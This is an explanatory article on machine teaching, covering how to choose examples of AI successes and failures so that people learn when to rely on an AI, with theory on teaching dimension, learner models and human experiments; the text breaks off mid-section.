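# Machine teaching: choosing examples that show people when an AI can be relied on

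## What it means to teach someone an AI's strengths and weaknesses

Machine teaching is the mathematical study of how to choose training examples when the teacher knows how the learner learns. The learner may be a computer program or a person. The theory can be used to teach people who work with an AI system where it does well and where it fails. A teacher who has already measured this can choose the examples of success and failure that teach it with the least effort.

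*When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?* (MIT News, 2022) gives the example of a radiologist who is unsure about an X-ray. If she asks a colleague, she can weigh his opinion by what she knows of his strengths and weaknesses. She has no such history with a new AI tool, and its explanation for a diagnosis may look convincing and still be wrong. Without teaching, people learn what an AI is good at by trial. In an experiment in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some users tested their AI partner on moves that looked obvious, hoping to learn from its response how to divide the work later.

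### From learning to teaching

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as spam and not spam. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its answers fit the labels. The decision boundary is the line or surface that separates cases with different labels. If a spam filter looks only at the number of suspicious words in an email, its boundary is a single point on a scale.

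Machine teaching reverses supervised learning, which starts with data and produces a classifier. In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) defined it as the problem of finding an optimal training set, given a learning algorithm and a target model. The target model is the rule the teacher wants to convey, and the training set, or teaching set, is the collection of examples the teacher chooses to show.

It may seem odd to go looking for data when one already has the answer. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, reply with a geologist who can tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart. She cannot put her decision boundary directly into a student's head, so she picks rock samples to show. They write the teacher's problem like this:

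minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ is what the learner concludes from the teaching set D

The teaching risk measures how far the learner ends up from the target. The teaching cost can be the number of examples or the mental effort they demand of a student, and η sets how much weight the teacher gives to it. To score a candidate set of examples, the teacher must first work out what the learner would conclude from it, so one optimisation problem is nested inside another. If the learner must reach the target exactly and the cost is just the number of examples, the smallest number that works is called the teaching dimension.

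Correct examples can still mislead a learner. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit the concept, and random draws with replacement from a finite list would produce either one equally often. But a learner who sees the first set will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2", which the second set rules out. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) distinguishes machine teaching, where the teacher selects examples with a learner in mind, from the neighbouring field of active learning, where the learner selects the query.

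In industry, "machine teaching" often means people teaching machines. In *Machine Teaching*, a Microsoft position paper, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) define the teacher as the person who transfers knowledge of a concept to a learning machine, and they aim to make that person more productive. Their concerns include version control and teachers who change their minds about a concept, such as one who is labeling web pages for "gardening" and decides halfway through that botanical gardens do not count. The framework of Zhu and colleagues also covers human teachers of machines, and even an attacker who feeds a spam filter doctored emails so that it learns to let spam through. Teaching people about an AI reverses the roles in the Microsoft paper, since the person is the learner and the teacher is a program or the designer who runs it.

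### Three things a person can learn

The geologist teaches the task itself. Her students leave better at naming rocks, and no AI need come into it.

A second possible target of teaching is when to rely on an AI at a task. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, explicitly distinguish this from teaching concepts. They assume that the person is an expert whose skill at the task stays fixed. The teaching changes the person's reliance rule, which is their rule for when to use the AI's answer and when to use their own. People can follow such a rule without writing it down. They arrive with a prior reliance rule, for example "take the AI's answer whenever I feel unsure", and follow it until teaching changes it. For this target, each example in the teaching set is a case together with a verdict on whose answer to use.

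One can also teach people to predict what an AI agent will do next. This means teaching them the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum that reverses when it meets stairs. If its designers reward it for collecting dirt and penalise it heavily for falling, it may take a long way round to reach dirt near a staircase. Owners of familiar machines already have some idea of how they will behave, but intuition may not be enough for unfamiliar or high-stakes ones. Predicting a robot's actions also saves time, because assembly robots often stop for safety when a person enters their workspace, and a worker who can anticipate the robot causes fewer stops.

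A person can predict what an AI will do without knowing when to rely on it. For example, a pedestrian may expect a delivery robot to wait at every kerb but not know whether to trust its reading of a street sign.

### Where the AI is usually right, and where to rely on it

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of both familiar and unfamiliar cases. A person is right on 90% of the familiar cases and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, and the two kinds are equally common. When they disagree, the person should overrule the AI on familiar cases and follow it on unfamiliar ones. This gives 85% correct answers, compared with 80% for always following the AI and 75% for never following it. Following the AI only on familiar cases gives 70%.

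The AI in this example is equally accurate everywhere, so a list of its strengths and weaknesses would be empty. A rule for when to rely on it still adds five points. The best rule compares the AI's expected error with the person's in each case, so it depends on the person as much as on the AI.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 lay participants.

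| Test | GPT-5-mini | Majority vote of participants | Single participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 81.7% | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 19.3% | 12.5% | 9.5% |

On the exam, the model was wrong four times out of five but was still the better source for these participants. On Hidden Agenda, it was usually right, and the majority vote did about as well, with a difference of one question out of 60. A participant working alone on Hidden Agenda would have done better to take the model's answer. Advice about when to rely on the same AI for the same questions should therefore depend on whether an individual or a group is using it.

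Knowing how accurate a person and an AI each are is not enough to tell how much a reliance rule can help. If each is right 80% of the time, a perfect rule would get every case right if they never fail together, but no rule would help if they fail on the same cases. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analyze this formally in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, building on earlier results by Peng and colleagues, who showed that a rule for combining two sources generally cannot beat both if it uses only their overall accuracies. The benefit depends on whether each side's errors get corrected by the other. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi also found that a large AI advantage can gradually make people less likely to step in.

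In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model was wrong and the participants right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers could have added about nine points to the model's score. Choosing by the confidence that the model and the participants reported added 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because the model's confidence was about the same on wrong answers as on right ones.

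In the wider literature, people with AI help tend to fall short of what the pair could do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (the usual unit for comparing scores across different tests). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. The same researchers had found a shortfall of 0.23 in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. The experiments differ a great deal, and misplaced reliance is only one possible cause of the shortfall, so these averages show that there is room for improvement but not that teaching would produce it.

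### The blurred-photo example

In a made-up example, an assistant labels road photos by whether they contain a traffic light. Each photo has a blur level from 0 (perfectly sharp) to 1 (nothing recognisable). The assistant is nearly always right up to some cut-off, say 0.6, and little better than chance above it. The person using it can look at the neighbouring frames of the video, so they are right on most photos at any blur level, though less often than the assistant on the clear ones. The best reliance rule is to use the assistant's answer up to 0.6 and one's own above that, so the person needs to learn only one number, the cut-off.

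Without the neighbouring frames, a person looking at the same blurred photo as the AI also becomes less accurate, so blur may be little help in deciding which of them to believe. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) tested 14 models that take both images and text on blurred photos, and all of them became less accurate. Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol lost as much accuracy as people did. At one blur level, Gemini named 61% of the objects and people named 59%. The comparison is rough because only four people were tested, but it gives no reason to expect today's models to fail at a blur level that people manage easily.

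In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues asked people to spot traffic lights in blurred road photos with help from Faster R-CNN, an image-recognition model of the time. The model was right on 78% of photos and people on 72%. The model's accuracy was 90% on photos with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. Participants got an information card that broke down the model's accuracy this way but gave only an overall figure for people. They couldn't tell from the card alone whether to overrule the model on photos with one to four lights, because people may have found those photos hard too.

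People can't measure blur by eye, so telling a user "0.6" doesn't help until they have seen photos at about that blur level. Real failures also seldom depend on a single measure such as blur. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) add that written guidelines need experts to draft them and that there is no standard method for doing so.

Before choosing examples, the designer must know when people should rely on the AI, which requires measuring both the AI and the person on cases with known answers. The AI should not have trained on these cases, or its accuracy will look too high. If the developer later replaces the model, the cut-off for relying on it may move and the old lesson may mislead people.

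### The best examples depend on the learner

Suppose the teacher shows two photos, one at blur 0.3 with the verdict "rely on the assistant" and one at 0.9 with the verdict "use your own answer". Anna places her cut-off halfway between them, at 0.6, which is correct. Ben is cautious and relies on the assistant only up to 0.3, the highest blur at which he has seen it succeed, so he will overrule a reliable assistant on every photo between 0.3 and 0.6. Showing him a success at 0.6 would correct his cut-off. But if Anna saw that photo together with the failure at 0.9, she would move her cut-off to 0.75 and rely on the assistant between 0.6 and 0.75, where its answers are no better than coin tosses.

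Zhu and colleagues show the same dependence in learning algorithms, where it can be calculated. The target is a straight line through the origin with slope 1. For ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, the single point (1, 1) is enough. Ridge regression is a variant that pulls its estimates towards zero. With a pull of strength 1, it computes the slope from a point (x, y) as xy/(x² + 1), so (1, 1) gives a slope of one half. To teach it the right slope, the teacher has to show it a point that is not on the line, such as (1, 2). If the strength is really 2, that same point gives a slope of two thirds, so a small error about the learner makes the example teach the wrong slope. With human students, showing a false point would mean lying to them, which Zhu and colleagues note may raise ethical questions.

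The teacher can look up the strength of the pull for an algorithm, but not for a person. The geologist can therefore optimise her choice of rocks only if she has a good model of how students learn from samples. Candidate models come from cognitive psychology. One is the exemplar model, in which people label a new case by its similarity to the examples they remember. A teacher can reduce the guesswork by asking questions and revising the learner model after each answer. That is harder when a single course has to serve many users, because Anna and Ben would then see the same photos. In general, no one set of examples teaches every learner perfectly, so the designer has to choose between serving the average user and protecting the one who would learn worst.

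## How few examples can fix a boundary

Anna and Ben ended up with different cut-offs because their two photos, at blur 0.3 and 0.9, left a wide gap between success and failure. A teacher can narrow the gap without knowing which of them is looking. A success at 0.59 and a failure at 0.61 put both of them within 0.01 of the correct cut-off, wherever each places it between the two photos. The classical theory of teaching builds on this idea. Its central question is how many examples a teacher needs for the examples to work on every learner whose rule fits them.

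### Ruling out every other rule

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) starts from a hypothesis class, the set of all rules the learner might consider. Each rule gives every possible case one of two labels, such as "rely on the assistant" and "use your own answer". A rule is consistent with a set of examples if it gives each one the label the teacher showed. The version space contains the rules consistent with every example the learner has seen. A set of examples is a teaching set for a target rule if, after the learner sees them, that rule is the only one left in the version space.

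Some rules in a class are easier to teach than others. The teaching dimension goes by the hardest one:

TD(C) = the maximum, over all rules c in the class C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c

A version of the blur example, adapted from *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015), has ten grades of blur. The assistant is reliable up to some grade and unreliable above it. There are eleven possible rules, since it may also be reliable at every grade or at none. To teach "reliable up to grade 6", the teacher shows a success at grade 6, which rules out all lower cut-offs, and a failure at grade 7, which rules out all higher ones. "Reliable at every grade" takes only one example, a success at grade 10. The teaching dimension is 2, because the nine rules between the two extremes each need two examples.

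Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work on any consistent learner. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could cheat by numbering the rules and photos beforehand and letting photo 6 stand for rule 6, whatever the photo showed. Every lesson would then take one example, so counting examples would be meaningless.

A few examples can teach a reliance rule that has several conditions. Suppose a designer records ten yes-or-no properties of each photo, and the assistant is reliable only on photos that are sharp, daylit and dry. The user knows that the rule is a list of required properties but not which ones are on it. Four examples are enough. The first is a success on a photo that has these three properties and none of the other seven, so none of the seven can be required. The other three are failures, each on a photo that lacks just one of the three. In general, Goldman and Kearns show that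 a rule with r required properties takes r + 1 examples, or r if every property is required. If the assistant is instead reliable within a range on each of d graded measures, such as blur and brightness, the teacher needs 2 + 2d examples, with successes at two opposite corners of the reliable area and a failure just outside each side.

Designers usually have to choose from a fixed pool of real cases. They can list every wrong rule a user might hold, note which ones each case contradicts, and then look for the fewest cases that together contradict them all. Goldman and Kearns prove that this is the same as minimum set cover, a well-known problem for which nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. A simple shortcut is to keep adding the case that contradicts the most remaining wrong rules. The resulting set is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a logarithmic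 factor.

### Two photos instead of a thousand

Now suppose blur varies continuously from 0 to 1, with the cut-off at 0.6, and the user first sees n photos at random blur levels, each with the correct verdict. These show only that the cut-off lies between the blurriest success and the sharpest failure. The nearest photo on each side of 0.6 is on average about 1/(n + 1) away, so the gap between them is about 2/(n + 1) wide. With 99 photos, the gap is about 0.02, and a user who picks its middle will be off by about 0.005 on average. The error is roughly proportional to 1/n, so ten times as many photos cut it to about a tenth.

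A user who can choose which photo to test next will learn faster. They start at 0.5, where the verdict is "rely". The verdict is "use your own answer" at 0.75 and at 0.625, then "rely" again at 0.5625. After four questions, the boundary must lie between 0.5625 and 0.625, a gap of one sixteenth of the scale. Each question halves the gap, so n questions leave a gap of 1/2ⁿ.

The teacher knows the cut-off is 0.6 and can show a success at 0.6 − ε/2 and a failure at 0.6 + ε/2, with ε as small as they like, so two examples are enough for any level of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues estimate that an error of 0.001 takes about 1000 random examples, about 10 chosen by the learner, or 2 chosen by the teacher. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) explains that a learner who chooses the examples still has to explore the boundary, while a teacher can guide them to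 it.

The comparison leaves out the measurements the teacher needed to find the cut-off. The saving is real when many users can share those measurements, but a system's only user may gain little.

### Teaching that an AI never fails

Some lessons that sound simple take many examples. Suppose an assistant answers 20 types of question and the user believes that it fails on at most one type. If the assistant fails on tax questions, one failed tax question is a complete teaching set, because the user already believes there is no second weakness. If the assistant never fails, the teacher has to show a success on all 20 types, because any type left out could still be the weak one.

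Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to show that the teaching dimension can be as large as one less than the number of rules, which is the maximum for any class. They also prove that removing a single rule from any class that reaches this maximum lowers its teaching dimension to one. Here the rule to remove is "never fails". A user who knows that the assistant fails on exactly one type can learn which type from one example. Teaching that the assistant fails on tax questions took one example even before the removal. Only "never fails" needed more, because under that rule there is no failure to show.

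The teacher again needs many examples whenever the user allows for more weaknesses than the assistant has. Suppose the user allows for up to three. If the assistant has exactly three, three examples are enough, one failure on each. If it has only two, the teacher has to show an example of all 20 types, because the user would think any skipped type might be the third weakness.

So showing only failures may give users a complete lesson, but only if they can tell that the list is complete. In the question example, failures are more informative than successes because the user expects the assistant to succeed almost everywhere. For an assistant that can handle at most one type of question out of 20, successes would be more informative. In the blur example, both are equally informative. The user assumes that the assistant gets worse as blur increases, so a success at 0.59 shows that it can also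 handle every sharper photo, whereas a success in the question example shows only that it can handle that type of question.

The count of 20 also depends on requiring an exact answer. A user who sees five successes and decides that the assistant never fails will be wrong about at most one type in 20. That error may be harmless if the type is film trivia but dangerous if it is drug doses.

### Learners who settle on a single boundary

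On a continuous blur scale, no teacher can meet Goldman and Kearns's requirement exactly, because infinitely many cut-offs fit between 0.59 and 0.61, or between any closer pair. The teaching dimension is therefore infinite for a learner who considers every cut-off that fits the examples. Liu and Zhu call this counterintuitive, because two examples are clearly enough for standard learning algorithms. These algorithms pick one boundary from the many that fit, and a teacher who knows how they pick can choose examples accordingly.

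A support vector machine, for instance, picks the boundary with the widest margin, the one as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. On the blur scale this is the halfway point, so Anna learns like a support vector machine. The two photos she sees needn't be close together, and 0.5 and 0.7 work as well as 0.59 and 0.61. Two examples are also enough when cases have many features, if the teacher chooses them so that the target boundary crosses the line between them at its midpoint and at a right angle.

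Liu and Zhu worked out the teaching dimension for three such algorithms. All three compute a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results and an offset. A classifier of this kind has its boundary where the score is zero. Doubling all the weights and the offset doubles the scores but doesn't move the boundary. In logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each label, doubled scores mean more confident predictions. Teaching the boundary is therefore easier than teaching the exact weights.

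| Learner | Examples to teach the boundary | Examples to teach the exact weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every consistent boundary | no finite number | no finite number |
| Support vector machine | 2 | about λ‖w‖² |
| Logistic regression | 2 | about λ‖w‖²/0.28 |
| Ridge regression | has no boundary | 2 |

In the table, λ is the strength of the pull on the weights towards zero, and ‖w‖ is the length of the target's weight vector. If λ‖w‖² is 10, the support vector machine needs 10 examples and logistic regression needs 36. In Liu and Zhu's construction, these are copies of two examples, one from each side of the boundary, which the teacher repeats until they outweigh the pull. If the offset is fixed at zero, one example is enough to teach the boundary. The number of features does not appear in the table.

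Liu and Zhu did not test people, but by analogy, someone might see from two photos where the cut-off lies and still need repetition before acting on it with confidence.

### Weighing accuracy against effort

Zhu replaces the demand for an exact answer with a trade-off. The teacher chooses the set of examples D that will

minimise loss(D) + effort(D)

This is the earlier balance between teaching risk and teaching cost, with the weight η included in the effort. Zhu counts creating, delivering and absorbing the examples as effort.

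Zhu works this out for Bayesian learners. Such a learner begins with a degree of belief in every rule, the prior. After each example they multiply their belief in a rule by how probable that rule made the example, then rescale so that the beliefs add up to one. The teacher wants the final belief in the target θ* to be high, and the problem becomes

minimise −log p(θ* | D) + effort(D)

The teaching dimension is a special case. If the learner starts with equal belief in every rule and treats a contradicted rule as impossible, their belief in the target is one divided by the number of rules consistent with the examples. If each example also takes little enough effort, the best D is a smallest teaching set.

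The formula also gives a value to an unfinished lesson. A Bayesian user who thinks all 21 rules about the 20 question types are equally likely gives "never fails" a probability of 4.8%, which rises to only 9.1% after successes on ten types and reaches 100% after all 20. If every example takes the same effort, a partial lesson is never the best choice here, because each success removes a larger share of the remaining doubt than the one before. The teacher should show all 20 examples if the effort per example is less than about 0.15 (in the natural-log units of the loss) and none if it is more. Zhu gives another case where the best lesson can be empty, in which the learner is choosing between two bell curves and the examples may take too much effort for what they add.

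The effort term can also allow for limits of perception. For the blur cut-off, two photos a distance ε apart leave the learner with a loss of log ε, which keeps falling as the photos get closer. Zhu considers a learner who finds similar items hard to tell apart, and sets the effort at c/ε, which rises steeply for close pairs. The sum log ε + c/ε is smallest at ε = c, so with c = 0.1 the best photos are at 0.55 and 0.65. The formula c/ε is an assumption, and a designer would have to measure how well users can tell blur levels apart.

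### Learners who know how the teacher chooses

So far the learner has treated the examples as facts and ignored why the teacher picked them. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) studies learners who take the teacher's helpfulness into account. One of its illustrations is essentially the example of the 20 question types, where the classical number is 20.

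An earlier idea from Balbach reduces the number of examples needed to teach "never fails" to two. The user knows that a helpful teacher would teach any single weakness with one example, so a second example eliminates every single-weakness rule and leaves only "never fails". Zilles and colleagues reduce the number to one. A helpful teacher would never use a success to teach a weakness, so the user can conclude from the first success that the AI has none.

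By the same reasoning, the teacher can give the lesson about sharp, daylit and dry photos with two examples instead of four. The teacher shows two successes that share these three properties and differ in all the others. Many rules fit both photos, but a cooperative learner assumes that the properties the teacher kept constant must matter. Zilles and colleagues show that two examples are enough for every rule of this kind, including rules that forbid properties, no matter how many properties there are.

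Relying on so few examples is risky with real users. Suppose the single success came from a random product demonstration. A user who believes that a helpful teacher selected it would conclude from one correct answer that the assistant never fails. Experiments are needed to find out what people actually assume about how their examples were chosen.

An extra correct example can also confuse the user. Suppose there are three photos, one clear, one hazy and one very blurred. In one of Zilles and colleagues' schemes, showing the AI fail on the very blurred photo means "it fails only on very blurred photos", because the teacher would have picked a different example if it failed on hazy ones too. Showing it succeed on the clear photo means "it works only on clear photos". A user who sees both examples gets two incompatible messages, even though both examples fit either rule.

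Later models exclude such conflicts. In non-clashing teaching, no two rules may both be consistent with their combined teaching sets. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) applies this model to rules defined on networks. The teacher can meet the condition here, still with one example per lesson, by showing the hazy photo as a success when teaching the first rule and as a failure when teaching the second.

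### How well people fit the assumptions

The small numbers in this theory rest on four premises about the learner, and people can break all of them.

The teacher has to know the hypothesis class, which is the set of rules the user might consider. Suppose the success at 0.59 is a bright photo and the failure at 0.61 a dark one. A user who thinks that only blur matters learns the right cut-off, but one who also considers brightness may decide to rely on the assistant in good light. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, analyses a learner who picks at random from all the cut-offs that fit, on any feature. If the two photos differ by 0.02 in blur and by 0.5 in brightness, this learner settles on a brightness rule 96% of the time. Moving the photos closer together in blur makes a brightness rule even more likely. The teacher can avoid this by matching the photos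 in everything except blur, for example by blurring one photo to two different levels. Matching is harder with medical scans or legal questions, where perhaps nobody knows which features users have in mind.

Perfect memory matters most for long lessons. A user who has seen successes on all 20 question types but forgets one of them is left with two possible rules. If they think the two equally likely, their belief that the assistant never fails drops from 100% to 50%. A user shown two photos has less to forget, but still has to remember how blurred each one looked. The order of the examples makes no difference in the classical theory, but Zhu and colleagues note that people are often sensitive to it.

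Strict consistency means dropping a rule after a single counterexample, but people may reasonably take one failure for bad luck. Suppose a user thinks that the assistant gets one answer in ten wrong even on types it handles well, and every answer wrong on its weak type, if it has one. The user again starts with equal belief in all 21 rules. After one failed tax question, they give "fails on tax questions" a probability of one third. A second failure raises it to 83% and a third to 98%, so the lesson now takes about three examples instead of one.

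The labels may also be noisy, because the assistant still gets many photos above blur 0.6 right by luck. A designer can avoid this noise by labeling each photo with whether the user should rely on the assistant. But if the designer shows only whether the assistant was right, the user may see a failure at 0.7 and then a success at 0.8, and no cut-off fits both.

In *Human Active Learning*, Castro, Kalish and colleagues measured how well people find a single boundary when some labels are wrong. They told 33 students that spiky alien eggs mostly hatch snakes and smooth ones mostly hatch birds, and asked them to find the shape where this changes. The students knew that the shapes varied along one scale from 0 to 1, so they knew what kind of rule to look for. Each student saw 45 eggs per session and guessed the boundary after every third egg. The share of wrong labels ranged from 0 to 40%. One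 group saw random eggs, another chose which eggs to hatch, and a third saw eggs that an algorithm chose.

Students who chose their own eggs did better than those who saw random ones when there was little noise, but at 40% noise the two groups were indistinguishable. The choosers' errors shrank exponentially, as in the halving strategy, but more slowly than the theory allows. With random eggs, the errors sometimes shrank more slowly than 1/n. Eyesight may explain part of the shortfall. The students could only just tell apart two shapes that differed by 0.06, and perfect halving reaches a gap of about that size after four questions. If a teacher had shown them two eggs 0.02 apart with different labels, the eggs would have looked the same to them.

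When noise was high, the students who watched the algorithm's choices did better than those who made their own, but only six students watched. The algorithm was itself searching for the boundary from the noisy labels. Castro and colleagues did not test a teacher who knew the boundary from the start, so their results don't show whether people would learn it best from borderline eggs or from clear ones.

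## Clear cases or borderline cases

For a boundary on a single scale, the smallest teaching set is a pair of cases just either side of it, such as photos at blur 0.59 and 0.61. Many teachers would instead begin with the easiest cases, which are those farthest from the boundary, such as a perfectly sharp photo and a very blurred one. Engineers do something similar in curriculum learning, where they train a program on easy examples before harder ones.

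Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, contrast these two strategies. They cite an experiment by McCandliss and colleagues that supports starting with easy examples. Japanese speakers were learning to tell the English sounds "r" and "l" apart, using synthetic sounds that changed gradually from one to the other. They learned better if they first heard exaggerated versions from the two ends of this range.

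### How people teach a robot

Khan and colleagues asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photo cards of everyday objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card. They then held up cards one at a time and told the robot each label, using as few cards as they thought necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze, but nobody told the participants that it wasn't learning.

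Two cards would have been enough to show where the boundary was, but the participants used about eight on average, and none started near it. Twenty started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. When asked why, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

In the lecture slides *Capacity, Learning, Teaching*, Zhu (2013) compares these results with a follow-up in which 32 people taught a concept with lines.

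| Teacher's strategy | Graspable objects | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the boundary | 0% | 56% |
| Start at the extremes and move inwards | 48% | 19% |
| Work along the scale from one end | 42% | 25% |
| Show positive examples only | 10% | 0% |

Khan and colleagues had predicted this kind of change. Two lines differ in little except length, while a cat and a chair differ in many ways that don't affect whether a person can lift them by hand. Under the theory, teachers should start with examples at the boundary when the objects have no irrelevant features. Most people who taught with lines started there, but lines also differ from everyday objects in other ways. For instance, people already have ideas about what they can pick up, and may be unsure about objects close to their own boundary.

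Both experiments show what teachers choose to do, but they can't show whether the choice helps, because the robot in the first one wasn't learning. Khan and colleagues approached that question mathematically by working out which examples would be best for a learner who may focus on the wrong feature.

### The cost of irrelevant features

In 2012, Zhu analysed this kind of learner, who picks at random from all the cut-offs, on any feature, that fit the examples.

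Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, photos are equally common at every level, and the assistant is reliable up to a blur of 1/2. The teacher shows a failure at blur a and a success at blur b, with a above 1/2 and b below it. Any blur cut-off between b and a fits both photos, so the range of fitting blur rules has length a − b. On an irrelevant feature such as brightness, any cut-off between the two photos' levels also fits. Let c be the sum of the differences between the two photos' levels over all the irrelevant features. The learner picks a blur rule with probability (a − b)/(a − b + c).

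A blur rule with its cut-off at θ gives the wrong verdict on a share |θ − 1/2| of all photos. Added up over every θ between b and a, this comes to ½(1/2 − b)² + ½(a − 1/2)². A rule based on an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time, which adds ½c. Dividing by the total length gives the learner's expected error, or risk:

risk = [(1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

For a given distance between the two photos, the risk is lowest when they are equally far from the boundary. Writing s for that distance, the formula becomes

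risk = (s² + 2c) / [4(s + c)]

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best spacing:

s = −c + √(c² + 2c)

With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the best spacing is also 0, as in the classical theory. Two random photos differ by 1/3 on average in each feature, so c is typically 1/3 with one irrelevant feature and 3 with nine.

| Irrelevant spread c | Best positions for the two photos | Risk at the best positions | Risk at 0.49 and 0.51 | Risk at 0 and 1 |
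|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | as close to 0.5 as possible | close to 0% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1/3 | 0.23 and 0.77 | 27% | 47% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.06 and 0.94 | 43.6% | 49.7% | 43.8% |

A single irrelevant feature makes the borderline pair almost useless, because the learner will nearly always pick a rule based on that feature. If the photos are moved apart, the learner may pick a poor blur rule, but even that usually does better than a brightness rule. With nine irrelevant features, a learner shown the extremes does almost as well as one shown the optimal pair, so the teacher doesn't need to know how many features the learner is considering.

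The last row also shows that two examples help little even at the best positions, where the learner is wrong 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From easy to hard

Further examples reduce the error mainly by ruling out irrelevant features. A brightness rule fits only if every success is brighter than every failure, or the other way round. With one success and one failure, such a rule always fits unless the two photos are equally bright. If the teacher ignores brightness when choosing the photos, the chance that a brightness rule fits falls to one in three with two of each and to one in 35 with four of each.

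The best spacing shrinks as c shrinks. With ten features in all and c at its average value at each step, the best spacing is 0.87 for the first pair of photos, 0.65 for the second, 0.39 for the third, 0.21 for the fourth and 0.11 for the fifth. The teacher should therefore start with clear cases and move towards the boundary. The participants who began at both extremes with the robot also narrowed the gap as they went on. Khan and colleagues found that some of their theoretical curves match the pace of this narrowing reasonably well. The match is weak evidence for the theory, because nobody knows how many features the participants had in mind and each number of features gives a different curve.

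If the designer can match the two photos in everything except blur, c is close to zero and a borderline pair works again. When photos are hard to match, the derivation supports starting with clear examples.

This account assumes a learner who never forgets an example or sees a misleading label. Relaxing those assumptions gives a separate argument for clear cases.

### Deciding from a few memories

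People who have to judge an uncertain case often think back to similar ones. Suppose the better of two baseball teams wins 70% of the time, and a fan predicts each game by recalling three similar games at random and going with the majority. Sometimes two or three of the recalled games will be upsets, so the fan picks the better team only 78% of the time and predicts 61% of games correctly. Always picking the better team would give 70%. Years of watching baseball won't close the gap if the fan still recalls only three games at a time.

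Giguère and Love (2013) argue that human decisions have this limit. *Training our ability to make decisions on uncertain outcomes* (Bownds, 2013) reproduces their abstract and an illustration with two overlapping categories, A and B. An ideal classifier uses all its training examples and always gives the same answer for the same item. A person who recalls only three examples may happen to recall mostly Bs for an item that is probably an A, so that person's boundary between the categories in effect moves from one decision to the next.

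As a remedy, Giguère and Love propose training people on an idealised version of the world, in which every item carries its most likely label. If the fan had only ever seen the better team win, any three games the fan remembered would have the same winner, and the fan would reach 70%.

Medical Xpress' *'Clean' your memory to pick a winner, study says* (2013) describes how Giguère and Love tested this with real baseball games. Participants predicted the winners of Major League games and were told after each prediction whether they were right. One group got the true results, while the other got fictional results in which the higher-ranked team always won. Both groups then predicted the rest of the games without feedback, and the group trained on the fictional results did significantly better. Its accuracy was comparable to that of a statistical model built to predict as well as possible.

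A teacher who labels each case with advice on whether to rely on the AI is also idealising the cases, but without making anything up. "Use your own answer" is good advice for a very blurred photo even if the assistant happened to label it correctly. Telling users that the assistant had mislabelled the photo would be a lie, like the fictional baseball scores.

### A model of limited memory

Giguère and Love chose their idealised examples by intuition. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) instead calculated the best teaching set for the Generalized Context Model, an exemplar model of human memory that the psychologist Robert Nosofsky introduced in 1986.

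In their experiment, people sorted lines into two categories, which for simplicity can be called "short" and "long". The learner compares a new line with every remembered example. An example at distance d adds e^(−kd) to the evidence for its own label, so an identical line adds 1 and a very different one adds almost nothing. If S_long and S_short are the totals for the two labels, then

P("long") = (g + S_long)^γ / [(g + S_long)^γ + (g + S_short)^γ]

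Here k controls how quickly similarity fades with distance, and g stands for irrelevant background memories that add equally to the evidence for both labels. Patil and colleagues interpret the exponent γ, the capacity parameter, through a related model in which a person recalls examples one at a time until the evidence for one label leads by a set number of steps. The formula gives the same average answers as that model when the required lead is γ steps, so someone with a low γ decides from few memories.

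Suppose the evidence, including the background, is 12 to 10 in favour of "long". A learner with γ at 4.8, the value that best fitted participants in one of Giguère and Love's experiments, answers "long" 71% of the time. Patil and colleagues also considered a high-capacity learner with γ ten times as large, which would answer "long" more than 99.9% of the time. Both learners have the same examples in memory, but only the second reliably chooses the answer with slightly more evidence.

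They then asked which 20 examples would give each learner the fewest errors on 60 test lines, with lengths spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the boundary at 0.5. The two categories overlapped, so even a learner who knew the exact boundary would get 21.6% wrong. The researchers compared four teaching sets:

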